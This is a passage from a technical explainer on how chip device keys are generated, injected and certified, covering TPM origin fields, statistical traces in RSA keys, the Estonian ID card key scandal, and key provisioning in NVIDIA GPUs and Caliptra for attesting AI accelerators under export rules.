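A chip with only an injected elliptic-curve key d can't use d as an ML-DSA key, because the two schemes need different mathematical objects. It could treat d as a seed and run it through a KDF to get a new key. But a replacement becomes urgent when attackers can calculate d from the public key Q, and they could then run the same KDF and get the new key too. If d instead comes from a separate seed, breaking the elliptic curve reveals d but not the seed, as long as the KDF remains secure.

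A chip with a good TRNG and spare protected storage can also generate a new random key in the field, however it got its original one. A chip without them needs another injection, which may mean returning the device to a trusted facility. The seed's advantage is therefore greatest in small, cheap chips that have neither.

#### Getting a certificate for the new key

The old certificate contains the old public key, so each of these chips needs a new certificate. The issuer has to learn the new public key and be sure that it belongs to the chip.

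The easiest way is for the chip to sign its new public key with the old key and export it. The issuer can trust this signature only while the old algorithm is still secure. After a break, an attacker who has calculated the old private key can sign a request for a public key of their own, and the issuer can't distinguish it from the chip's request. A manufacturer that relies on this method has to finish the change on every device, including those switched off in a warehouse, before attackers can break the old keys.

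A vendor that kept the seeds can calculate the new public keys and issue certificates without contacting the chips. It can also authenticate a chip with a symmetric key, as Intel's provisioning server does, and symmetric methods don't depend on the mathematics behind RSA or elliptic curves. But the vendor has to protect its copies of the seeds for the life of the product, because anyone who stole them could calculate the new keys as easily as the old ones.

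A manufacturer can avoid that choice by certifying a second key before the chip leaves the factory. The chip derives an ML-DSA key as well as an elliptic-curve key, and the issuer signs certificates for both. This takes more time on the tester, and it helps only if the replacement algorithm is one the manufacturer picked.

To derive a post-quantum key from its seed, the chip also has to safely receive the software that implements the new algorithm. If the weakness affects the signatures on software updates, attackers may be able to sign updates too. Richardson warns that to replace the public key that devices use to check updates, a manufacturer may have to recall every device and service it with special equipment, or even replace the hardware.

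## How a buyer can tell where a key was generated

A buyer can't tell from a chip's signatures where its device key came from. The chip uses the private key d in the same calculation whether it generated d or received it from a tester, and the public key Q = dG depends only on d. If the vendor ever held d, no measurement on the chip can show whether a copy still exists elsewhere. The buyer has to rely on indirect evidence, much of which comes from the vendor.

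### What the chip and its certificate declare

A TPM has a flag called tpmGeneratedEPS that, when set, reports that the TPM generated its own endorsement primary seed (EPS), from which its endorsement keys are derived. If the flag is clear, the manufacturer created the seed elsewhere and injected it. Software on the computer can read the flag with an ordinary query.

A buyer who wants on-chip generation can reject every TPM whose flag is clear, which indicates an injected seed, because a manufacturer has little reason to claim an injection that never happened. A set flag is weaker evidence that the TPM generated its own seed. The manufacturer writes the firmware that answers the query, so it can inject a seed and still set the flag. An honest manufacturer could also set it wrongly by accident, by reusing firmware that always sets the flag.

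A signature on the answer wouldn't solve this, because a manufacturer with a copy of the seed could produce the signature too. The same problem limits a newer proposal, *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)* (Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), which defines a standard way for a device to state in an attestation report how it protects a particular key. This is useful for keys that the device makes later, once the verifier trusts the device key that signs the report, but the report can't prove where the device key itself came from.

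The issuer can also state the key's origin in the endorsement certificate. The Trusted Computing Group defines a field called ekGenerationType with five possible values:

| Value | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | internal | The TPM's firmware generated the key |
| 1 | injected | The key came from outside, and the manufacturer inserted it in a controlled environment |
| 2 | internalRevocable | As for "internal", with a certificate that the issuer can revoke |
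| 3 | injectedRevocable | As for "injected", with a certificate that the issuer can revoke |
| 4 | firmwareLimited | A component such as the TPM's bootloader measured the firmware and produced a key bound to it |

Another field shows whether the key was generated at the TPM manufacturer, the computer's manufacturer or the certificate's signer. A buyer could use it to learn which company to ask about copies of the key.

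An entry can be literally true and still mislead a buyer. A TPM 2.0 derives its endorsement keys from a seed, so the firmware still generates the key even if the manufacturer injects the seed. The manufacturer could then enter "internal", which would be literally true, and still be able to recompute the key. "firmwareLimited" doesn't show where the secret behind the key came from either.

If the vendor issued the certificate, a false entry at least carries the vendor's signature, so a buyer who found other evidence that the key was injected could use the certificate in a contract dispute.

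Few buyers are likely to find the field, however. The first version of the certificate profile for TPM 2.0, from 2014, made these security statements optional. The December 2018 version says certificates "should not" include them, which in standards language discourages the practice without forbidding it. The change history gives no reason. The Trusted Computing Group repeated the advice in its July 2024 draft, even though that draft also added the fifth value to the field. The current version of the profile is 2.7, dated 19 March 2026. A buyer who wants the statement should ask for it in the purchase contract, because a manufacturer that leaves it out may be following the earlier advice.

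The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2021), a set of requirements for security evaluations, defines roots of trust as "components that must be trusted because misbehavior cannot be detected". These include the part of a TPM that reports its identity.

### Traces in RSA keys

A vendor's RSA keys can contain unintended evidence of where they were generated, because programs search for primes in different ways and some of the differences show in the public modulus.

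Suppose a chip sets the two highest bits of each 1,024-bit prime to 1. Each prime is then at least three-quarters of 2^1024, so the modulus is at least 9/16 of 2^2048. A factory computer might instead pick each prime at random between 2^1024/√2 and 2^1024, which still guarantees a 2,048-bit modulus. About 4.4% of the computer's moduli would be below 9/16 of 2^2048, smaller than any the chip can generate.

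A single modulus in that range proves that the chip's usual program didn't make the key, but either program could have produced a modulus above it. If many keys are checked and none falls in the range, that is strong evidence that the factory computer didn't make them. If it had made 100 keys, the chance of none falling in the range would be about 1%, and for 1,000 keys it would be less than one in 10^19.

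The remainder when a modulus is divided by 3 can also help identify the program that generated the key. Some programs reject a prime p if p − 1 is a multiple of 3. All their large primes therefore leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so all their moduli leave a remainder of 1. Without this rule, about half the moduli leave 1 and half leave 2, so 20 moduli would all leave 1 by chance only about once in a million times.

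If a key lacks a mark that the chip's own software normally leaves, that can indicate that the software did not generate it. The two Infineon TPM keys without the ROCA flaw are an example, since the chip's software would have produced keys with the flaw.

Elliptic-curve keys contain no comparable evidence. If two machines each choose the private key d uniformly at random from the permitted range, their public keys have the same distribution, so a buyer cannot tell the machines apart however many keys they examine. Only a fault, such as a repeated key, would be visible in the public keys.

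### The Estonian identity cards

Traces of this kind exposed Gemalto, the company in the SIM card case, which manufactured Estonia's identity cards. Estonians use the cards to log in to online services, sign documents with legal force and vote. Each card has two key pairs, one for logging in and one for signing. Gemalto's contract required each card to generate its keys on the chip and never let the private keys leave it.

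After a critic suggested that the state might have copies of everyone's private keys, Kivimägi replied in *Rebuttal*, on behalf of the Interior Ministry's IT center, that nobody loads keys onto a card because "the card generates them itself". Kivimägi also wrote that the chip is locked after production and can't be changed. But cardholders could renew their cards at home or at a police service point, and a renewed card could receive new keys.

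#### How the keys gave the manufacturer away

Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, analyzed a collection of the card certificates that Estonia publishes and found several cases in which different people's cards had the same key, so those people could impersonate each other. According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, Parsovs reported the problem to the state's Information System Authority (RIA) in February 2017, but RIA did not take his word for it. After dealing with the ROCA flaw, which affected newer cards, RIA asked the Estonian company Cybernetica to check his finding.

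Identical keys alone didn't prove that Gemalto had made them outside the cards, because a bad random number generator in the chip could also have produced duplicates. For example, if about 75,000 cards had each generated two keys with only 32 bits of randomness per key, two or three matching pairs would be expected. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica told Postimees that nothing could explain two cards generating exactly the same key, which is true only if the cards' generators work.

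The statistical evidence was more conclusive. Researchers from Cybernetica and the University of Tartu found that the public keys of older cards renewed at police service points shared characteristics. Ansper called the chance that the cards had generated these keys themselves "microscopic". Ansper also said a public key can reveal which device or program made it. A single key may give only a hint, but the analysts had tens of thousands.

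The affected cards can be compared with similar cards that owners had renewed from home computers. ID.ee's official announcement, *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, lists the renewed cards as unaffected. A fault in the chip's generator should have appeared in both groups.

Parsovs found a separate manufacturing flaw in the same certificates. Some contained corrupted RSA moduli, and in one case this allowed full recovery of the matching private key. If the issuer had required proof of possession, it would probably have caught the corrupted keys, but not the keys made outside the cards, which worked normally.

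#### The number of cards

Cybernetica and the university researchers counted 74,581 cards with keys generated outside the chip. According to ID.ee, these cards were identity cards issued between 2011 and 16 October 2014 and residence cards issued up to 17 December 2014, all renewed at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017. About 12,500 were still valid at the time of the May 2018 announcement.

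The police revoked those cards' certificates from 1 June 2018, so their owners could no longer use them online. The state replaced cards under warranty if they had more than three months left. RIA knew of no misuse and said all earlier signatures and votes remained valid.

The keys may have been strong, but somebody might have kept copies, which would work without the card or its PIN. *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Svenda, 2025) classifies the duplicates as a key-management flaw and ROCA as a mathematical one. The statistics could show where the keys came from, but not what happened to them afterward. When asked whether anyone had stolen keys, Ansper said that finding out would take a very thorough investigation and that even this might not be possible.

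Newer Estonian cards generated their own keys, as the contract required. This replaced the risk that a key could be copied with the risk that outsiders could compute it, because these cards had the ROCA flaw. The flaw affected about 750,000 cards, roughly ten times the number with externally generated keys.

#### Gemalto's reply and the lawsuits

Gemalto gave no reason for making keys outside the cards, because it denied breaking the contract. Ansper guessed that the company wanted to save time, since on-chip generation could take minutes and people were waiting at the service points. The police said they had not known about the practice, although Postimees reports that Gemalto had set up the police's own machines to do it.

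On 26 September 2018 the police asked Harju County Court for a contractual penalty of €152 million, or about €2,000 per affected card. In ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*, Krista Aas, the police's deputy director general, said Cybernetica's analysis "clearly showed" that the breach required Gemalto's knowledge and deliberate action. That article puts the number of cards at more than 700,000, but ERR News' later *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* agrees with the official figure of more than 74,000.

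Gemalto denied breaching its obligations and called the claim far out of proportion to the amount the police had offered in settlement talks. The following month, Gemalto (2018) announced its own lawsuit, accusing the police of wrongly ending those talks.

In February 2021, Gemalto, by then part of Thales, agreed to pay Estonia €2.2 million in a settlement. The payment is usually linked to the ROCA dispute, and it is unclear how much of it, if any, was for the keys made outside the cards. The full amount was less than 2% of the penalty the police had demanded, so the risk of being caught might not deter a manufacturer much.

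Thales later won the work back. According to RIA's *service providers need to prepare their IT systems* (2025), it was due to take over card production on 14 November 2025, with another company, Zetes, creating the certificates. A separate issuer makes it harder for the card manufacturer to certify false identities, but an issuer that receives only public keys can't tell where they were generated any better than Parsovs could.

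#### A more careful manufacturer

Parsovs and Cybernetica had three advantages that a dishonest manufacturer could remove: the certificates were public, keys generated by the outside program had different patterns from those generated by the chip, and somebody had put the same key on more than one card.

A manufacturer that injects keys could hide this by running a copy of the chip's own key-generation program on a factory computer, so that the injected keys have the same statistical marks as keys generated on the chip. Injecting a seed would be even simpler, because the chip would derive the RSA key itself and leave its usual marks. The manufacturer could also compare keys before using them, to avoid duplicates. Public keys can therefore reveal careless injection, but a lack of suspicious traces is only weak evidence that the keys were generated on the chip.

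The test still takes little effort, and a buyer with a large order can do it without the vendor's help. The buyer has the chips generate a few thousand new RSA keys, then compares them with the factory-installed keys. A clear difference between the two sets would need an explanation. If the chips offer only elliptic-curve keys, the buyer has little to compare.

### Audits, published code and witnessed production

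#### Factory audits

An auditor can examine the machines that handle keys, including the export policies of the HSMs and the software on the testers. In Estonia, an auditor who reviewed the renewal software before the police installed it might have found that it generated keys. The police carried out a service audit after the researchers had found the problem. According to the audit, the police had been unaware of it.

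Audits are best at finding bad practices that nobody is trying to hide, such as logging unencrypted keys. A dishonest vendor can change the settings before the auditor arrives and change them back afterward. Unannounced visits and configuration records that the factory can't edit make this harder.

An audit that samples chips can also miss injected keys. Suppose a vendor injects keys into 1% of its chips and an auditor watches the production of 100 chips chosen at random. The auditor has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one injection. The auditor would have to watch about 300 chips for a 95% chance, and the vendor must not know which ones the auditor will choose.

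An auditor who finds a file of private keys has proved that copies exist. Finding no file doesn't rule out copies, because the auditor searched only the machines that the factory showed. A deletion log doesn't rule them out either, because somebody may have copied the file before it was deleted.

Vendors sometimes tell evaluators that they inject keys, as STMicroelectronics did for its TPMs. A buyer should read the certification documents before paying for an audit, because a vendor's admission of this is much more reliable than a denial.

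#### Published provisioning code

Published code lets a buyer check what the factory program is supposed to do. A reader of OpenTitan's program can confirm that it draws the chip's root secret from the chip's own random number generator and doesn't send the secret out. If the code compiles to an identical file for everyone who builds it, independent parties can also confirm that the program the vendor signed matches the published version.

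None of this proves that the factory ran that program on a particular chip. The vendor could sign a second program that injects keys, use it on some chips and publish only the first. A chip's read-only startup code could make this harder by hashing the factory program and recording the result in fuses. To falsify the record, the vendor would then need chips with different startup code, which a laboratory could discover by taking some apart.

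If the buyer can establish that the published program ran and that the hardware works as designed, the code is good evidence that the factory has no copy of the key. Published code helps less when the key is injected, because the buyer also needs to know what the outside equipment did with the key.

#### Witnessed production

A buyer's staff can watch the chips being made and record all the data that enters and leaves them. In a factory that uses on-chip generation, every chip should receive the same program. Any value that differs from chip to chip needs an explanation, since it could be an injected key or seed.

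Some of those values have legitimate uses but could still serve as seeds. For example, a dishonest program could derive the device key from OpenTitan's wafer authentication secret, and the recording would look the same. The witnesses therefore need to know which program the chip is running. The recording also has to begin when the die first receives power, because otherwise the factory could have written a seed before the witnesses arrived.

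The witnesses can also time key generation. RSA generation times vary, so they would have reason to suspect injection if every chip finished almost immediately or after exactly the same delay. However, a dishonest factory could add random delays to imitate this variation, and elliptic-curve generation is too fast and regular for the check to be useful.

Witnesses can also provide evidence about whether copies survive when the factory injects keys, if they control everything that leaves the room. The plan for the Clipper chip, which used a laptop in a vault, came close to this. If witnesses had examined the laptop beforehand, kept it off any network and watched its destruction, they would have had good reason to believe that no copy survived. The procedure would be slow and expensive for millions of chips, and it would provide no evidence about chips made before the witnesses arrived.

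Witnesses at the factory can't see inside the chip. They wouldn't detect a design that computes its key from its serial number and a hidden secret, because the factory wouldn't have to send the chip anything suspicious.

#### Replacing the key after delivery

A buyer who can't get convincing evidence of where the factory key was generated can sometimes have the chip generate a new key after delivery, then certify that key with the buyer's own certificate authority. Any copy of the factory key is then useless against the buyer's servers, provided those servers no longer accept the vendor's certificate.

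To make sure the new public key comes from the chip, the buyer should connect the chip directly to a machine the buyer controls rather than rely on a request signed with the old key. If the chip supports joint generation, the buyer can also check that the new key includes a random number the buyer supplied.

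## Device keys in AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models, such as NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) released in 2022. A company that rents an H100 from a cloud provider can request a signed attestation report to check that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. Some proposals for governing AI would also use signed reports to show regulators where exported chips are or what they are computing. The owner of a smuggled chip would want to falsify such a report, so regulators need to know who could sign one.

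### What NVIDIA discloses about the H100's key

Every H100 has its own elliptic-curve key pair. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a March 2023 slide deck (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), shows a block of "IK fuses" (IK stands for identity key) inside the GPU. The public key is in a separate memory chip attached to the GPU, and NVIDIA's driver software uses it to build the device certificate. Someone could overwrite that memory, but the issuer's signature wouldn't match a different public key.

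Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the drivers' messages to the GPU, then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents (Gu, Valdez et al., *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025). According to the patents, the factory burns the identity key into fuses while making the silicon, and only a security processor called SEC2 can read it. NVIDIA's slides show a different processor handling attestation. The researchers consider the discrepancy unimportant for users, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. A patent can cover designs that a company never builds, so the account of the fuses is less certain than if NVIDIA had published it in a specification for the H100.

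Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, gives a similar account on its page *Nvidia Hopper H100*. It adds that NVIDIA's certification authority issues a certificate for the matching public key.

These sources describe where the key is stored, but not where it came from:

| Question | Published answer for the H100 |
|---|---|
| What type of key is it? | Elliptic curve, different in every GPU |
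| Where is the private key stored? | In fuses inside the GPU |
| Who certifies the public key? | An NVIDIA issuer called the Provisioner CA |
| Where is the private key generated? | Not disclosed |
| Does NVIDIA or a supplier keep a copy? | Not disclosed |

A key described as "burned into the fuses" could have come from the GPU's own random number generator, from a tester, or from an HSM that sent it encrypted. Intel uses similar words for a processor key that it says it later removes from its own systems. A buyer therefore can't take the phrase to mean that the key was generated on the chip.

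There is even less information about newer GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 follow-up by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, reports that NVIDIA's driver can start the security processors in Blackwell GPUs in a different order. The experiments used H100s, and the paper doesn't describe how a Blackwell GPU gets its key.

#### From the fuses to a signed report

When the H100 starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, separate from its identity key. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key to sign reports.

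A verifier receives five certificates. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU. The other three, for the provisioner, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root, come from the driver. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks the signatures and queries an NVIDIA server for the certificates' revocation status.

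The report contains 64 measurement records, many of them hashes of firmware or settings. The verifier downloads the expected values from NVIDIA and compares them with the records.

Someone with a copy of the GPU's identity key could forge a report without knowing how the GPU derives its attestation key. They could generate their own attestation key on an ordinary computer and certify it with the identity key. They could download NVIDIA's expected values, copy them into a report, and sign it. The report would pass every check until NVIDIA revoked the certificate.

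Someone with the Provisioner CA's signing key could instead certify an identity key of their own. NVIDIA doesn't disclose where the GPU's Provisioner CA operates, but it gives more detail about some of its other products.

#### NVIDIA's switches and network cards

Data centers connect large groups of GPUs through switches, which also sign attestation reports. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers the switches in its GB200 systems, states that the private keys are "only known to and accessible by the attesting entities themselves", meaning the security chips that sign the reports. If this is literally true, no copies exist outside those chips. But the statement doesn't cover the GPUs, and it could describe a key that a factory injected before deleting its own copy.

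One of these security chips is a TPM, which NVIDIA gets from another manufacturer. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* describes three levels of certificate authority. A root authority certifies an intermediate authority at NVIDIA's headquarters, which certifies separate authorities for the manufacturing facilities. The facility authorities sign the certificates of individual devices. Someone who stole a facility's signing key could forge identities, but NVIDIA could revoke that facility's authority and leave the others in use.

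The TPM derives its attestation key from its endorsement hierarchy, and therefore from the seed that the manufacturer may inject or let the chip generate. A manufacturer that injected the seed and kept a copy could probably recompute the key that signs NVIDIA's reports. NVIDIA's assurance about who knows the key therefore depends partly on how another company manufactures the TPM.

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* covers a network card. The factory writes the device certificate into protected memory, and the card generates further certificates each time it starts. This account covers the certificate but not where the private key comes from. Customers can add their own certificate chains to the card, so a large buyer doesn't have to rely on NVIDIA as the only issuer.

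NVIDIA both vouches for its network devices and supplies their expected firmware measurements, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Customers can write their own verification software, but they still depend on NVIDIA's certificates and measurements unless they add their own.

### How a chip with Caliptra gets its key

Caliptra, the open-source security block, has a published procedure for creating its secret seed. In version 2.0 of the Caliptra specification, from July 2025, CHIPS Alliance gives chip vendors two options. An HSM or other outside equipment can generate a 512-bit seed and write it into the chip, or Caliptra's own random number generator can supply it. The second option is new in this version and works as follows:

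1. With the chip in its manufacturing state, the tester sets a bit through the test port to request a seed.
2. At the next start, Caliptra's read-only program confirms that the chip is in this state and takes 512 bits from the random number generator.
3. The program sends the number to the controller for the fuses and signals that it has finished.
4. The tester carries out the electrical steps that burn the fuses, such as raising the voltage.
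5. The tester restarts the chip and asks for a certificate signing request. Caliptra derives its key pair from the seed and puts the request in a shared memory, where the tester can read it.
6. The tester forwards the request to the issuer's HSM, which checks the attached keyed checksum and signs the certificate.

The tester controls when the chip makes its seed but doesn't supply the seed itself. The vendor still has to integrate Caliptra correctly. For instance, the chip's designers set the address to which Caliptra sends the seed in step 3, and they must make sure a tester can't read the seed there. The vendor also has to control who has the token that can reopen debug access to Caliptra's processor during manufacture.

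A chip with the newest version of Caliptra can still have an injected seed. Version 2.0 has a "passive" mode, in which another part of the chip controls startup and the seed comes from outside, as in the older procedure. A buyer who wants on-chip generation therefore has to ask which mode the vendor used.

#### Protection for an injected seed

Caliptra treats the value in the fuses as encrypted. At each cold start, its hardware decrypts the value with a key built into the circuit, derives the identity key from the decrypted value, and then erases the decrypted value. A test house that injected the value and kept a copy would also need the circuit's key to calculate the chip's private key.

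CHIPS Alliance calls the circuit's key a "class" key, which suggests that all chips of one type share it. If so, a foundry might be able to work it out from the layout. The foundry and the test house together could then recompute every device key, which neither could do alone. The specification tells vendors to ask whether anyone involved in injecting seeds could also use the circuit's key or put the same seed into several chips.

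The specification also notes that version 1.0 left certificate requests open to substitution, a weakness that the keyed checksum in step 6 addresses.

#### Who carries out each step

The three arrangements that Trippel and colleagues describe also affect whether the chip arrives with a certificate:

| Arrangement | Seed provisioned on | Certificate requests collected by | Certificates signed by | State of the chip on delivery |
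|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner builds its own chips | The owner's tester | The owner | The owner, during production or later from a database | Depends on the owner's own process |
| Vendor builds for one owner | The vendor's tester | The vendor | The owner, when the chips arrive | Seed but no certificate |
| Vendor sells on the open market | The vendor's tester | The vendor | The vendor | Seed and certificate |

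In the second arrangement, the vendor can't certify false keys under the owner's authority, but it can submit false requests. The owner therefore has to protect the list of requests or collect them again from the delivered chips. If the vendor injected the seeds, it could also have kept copies, in which case the owner would be certifying keys that the vendor can recompute.

#### A second secret from the owner

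The owner can reduce this risk by adding randomness after delivery. Caliptra has four eight-byte slots for this randomness, which CHIPS Alliance calls field entropy. It combines their contents with its original seed to derive a second identity key, which someone who copied only the seed can't compute.

The first registration of the second key is difficult to secure because the chip signs that key with its first key, and a thief who has the seed could do the same. The owner should therefore register the second key over a direct connection to the chip and accept only that key afterwards. CHIPS Alliance recommends keeping a list of accepted keys because no general service exists for revoking the keys' certificates.

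Field entropy doesn't help if someone reads the fuses after the owner has filled the slots, for example while the chip is away for repair. A second-hand buyer may also find all four slots already used.

### What AMD, Google and others publish

CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, meaning that the companies have committed to including it. In a presentation, CHIPS Alliance (2025) names GPUs among the intended uses and lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the companies governing the project.

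Neither document confirms that a particular AI accelerator contains Caliptra. "Cloud chips" could include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) or Microsoft's accelerators, or it could mean only processors and network chips. NVIDIA's role in the project doesn't show that its GPUs use Caliptra. The specification doesn't describe how Google provisions device keys in TPUs.

AMD gives few details about device keys in its accelerators. In its July 2026 announcement of the Instinct MI400 series, AMD (2026) lists secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs. In promotional material for Helios, the rack-sized system built from these GPUs, it also lists "device-level attestation". Attestation normally requires a key in the device, but AMD doesn't explain in either text how the key gets there. AMD's server processors almost certainly depend on secrets that AMD keeps, but its accelerators may work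 differently.

To find out who could copy the keys of today's AI accelerators, a regulator would have to get most of the answer privately from the vendors. Caliptra's design is public, but the vendor chooses how to provision the seed.

### Signed reports as a tool of AI governance

The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips, but smugglers have moved some to places where they aren't allowed. Signed location reports could help officials notice when a chip has left its approved site.

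A chip could report its position, for example from a satellite receiver. Relying on that report requires trustworthy firmware and a trustworthy receiver as well as a secret key, and an owner can feed the receiver false satellite signals.

A timed challenge requires less trust. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 6 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 3 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is no more than about 600 kilometers from the server. A radio link at the full speed of light would raise the limit to 900 kilometers. Slow equipment can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, so the limit holds as long as only the chip can sign.

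That condition is essential because an owner with a copy of the private key could use an ordinary computer near the server to answer every challenge while the chip runs on another continent. The response times would then reflect the computer's location rather than the chip's.

Existing attestation systems may need changes before they can support such a location test. NVIDIA's GB200 switches can include a 256-bit random number in a signed report, which prevents replay. But when a verifier uses the system's management controller, the controller collects the report as a background task, and the verifier has to check repeatedly whether it is ready. Each millisecond of delay adds about 100 kilometers to the possible distance, so an accelerator designed for location checks would have to respond more directly.

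In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how owners use their AI chips. Each chip would occasionally record a hash of the model it was training. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to show that the recorded hashes came from a permitted training run. If the records were signed with the device key, anyone who had that key could forge them. Altered firmware could also make a chip record the wrong hash, even if nobody had copied its key.

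#### The Chip Security Act

Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would have the Commerce Department require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have to tell the department about any credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with its security functions.

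The introduced text allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware and doesn't prescribe a technique. It sets no rules on where a chip's private key is generated or who may keep a copy. A vendor could therefore meet a general requirement for location verification with keys that its own staff or its test house can copy, unless the department's rules prohibited this.

### Who could have signed a false location report

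Suppose a regulator approves an accelerator for a data center 100 kilometers from the regulator's server and records the chip's public key before export. The owner then secretly moves the chip 5,000 kilometers away. At the next check, the server receives a correctly signed answer after 3 milliseconds, which is too soon for a signal to have traveled to the chip and back.

The chip can't have sent it, because a signal over fiber would need at least 50 milliseconds for the round trip. Somebody within about 300 kilometers of the server must have used the chip's private key. But the regulator doesn't know that the chip has moved, and sees only a normal answer. Who could have produced it depends on where copies of the key exist:

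| Copy of the key | Who could have signed the false answer |
|---|---|
| At the vendor | The vendor, a dishonest employee, an intruder in its systems, or anyone who got the key from them |
| At the test house | The test house, its staff, an intruder there, or anyone who got the key from them |
| Nowhere outside the chip | Only someone who extracted the key from this chip, or guessed it because the random number generator was weak |

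The owner can do it in the first two cases only with somebody's help or by stealing the key.

**A copy at the vendor.** The vendor may lose sales if regulators discover that its customers divert chips, which could give it a reason to help conceal the diversion. But it would risk prosecution and the loss of its export licenses, so a large vendor is unlikely to help a smuggler deliberately. It is more plausible that an employee would sell a few keys. If the vendor is in the regulator's own country, the regulator can at least inspect its HSMs and punish violations.

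A test house that keeps a copy of the device keys may be in a country where the regulator has no authority. The government there could order it to hand over the keys for a whole product line, then use them to hide any number of diverted chips. The vendor might never find out, because false answers made with these keys would be indistinguishable from real ones.

If no copy of the key exists outside the chip, the owner has to attack the chip itself. Confidential computing rests on the assumption that such attacks are rare. Gu and colleagues exclude opening the chip package from their threat model because it is difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. That assumption is weaker for a smuggler, who can work on the chip undisturbed for months. However, the smuggler wants to use the chip afterwards, so a method that destroys it is useless. A successful extraction also reveals only one key, while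 a file at the vendor or test house could contain millions.

#### Certificates and separate security chips

The regulator's record of the public key matters in all three cases because without it, the vendor, or someone who has stolen the issuer's signing key, could certify a new key for the same chip and answer with that key.

The key that signs location reports should be inside the accelerator. Some boards with an H100 also have a separate security controller, made by Microchip, which checks the GPU's startup firmware. If a regulator accepted signatures from a separate chip like this, the owner could remove the chip, leave it at the approved site and send the accelerator elsewhere.

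#### When governments don't trust each other

A US regulator might accept a US vendor keeping copies of device keys, because it can supervise the vendor, but another government would have less reason to accept this. Suppose two rival countries agreed to limit the training of large AI models and checked compliance using reports signed with the chips' device keys. If one country's vendor had copies of the keys, that country could forge reports for its own chips, or forge reports that made the other country appear to be cheating.

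On-chip generation would remove the copies, but the rival would need evidence that the factory had used it. The vendor's statement would probably not be enough.

Field entropy could help with this in accelerators that contain Caliptra. An inspector could fill and lock the four slots before export, connect directly to the chip, and register the resulting public key. Someone with a copy of the original seed could no longer sign for the chip, and neither could the inspector, because calculating the new private key requires both the seed and the slot values. The inspector would have to fill every slot, since an owner who could still write to one could change the key and blame a later failed check on routine maintenance. In an agreement between rivals, each side's inspectors could fill two slots. A vendor with the seed then couldn't calculate the key as long as at least one side's inspectors kept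 their values secret.
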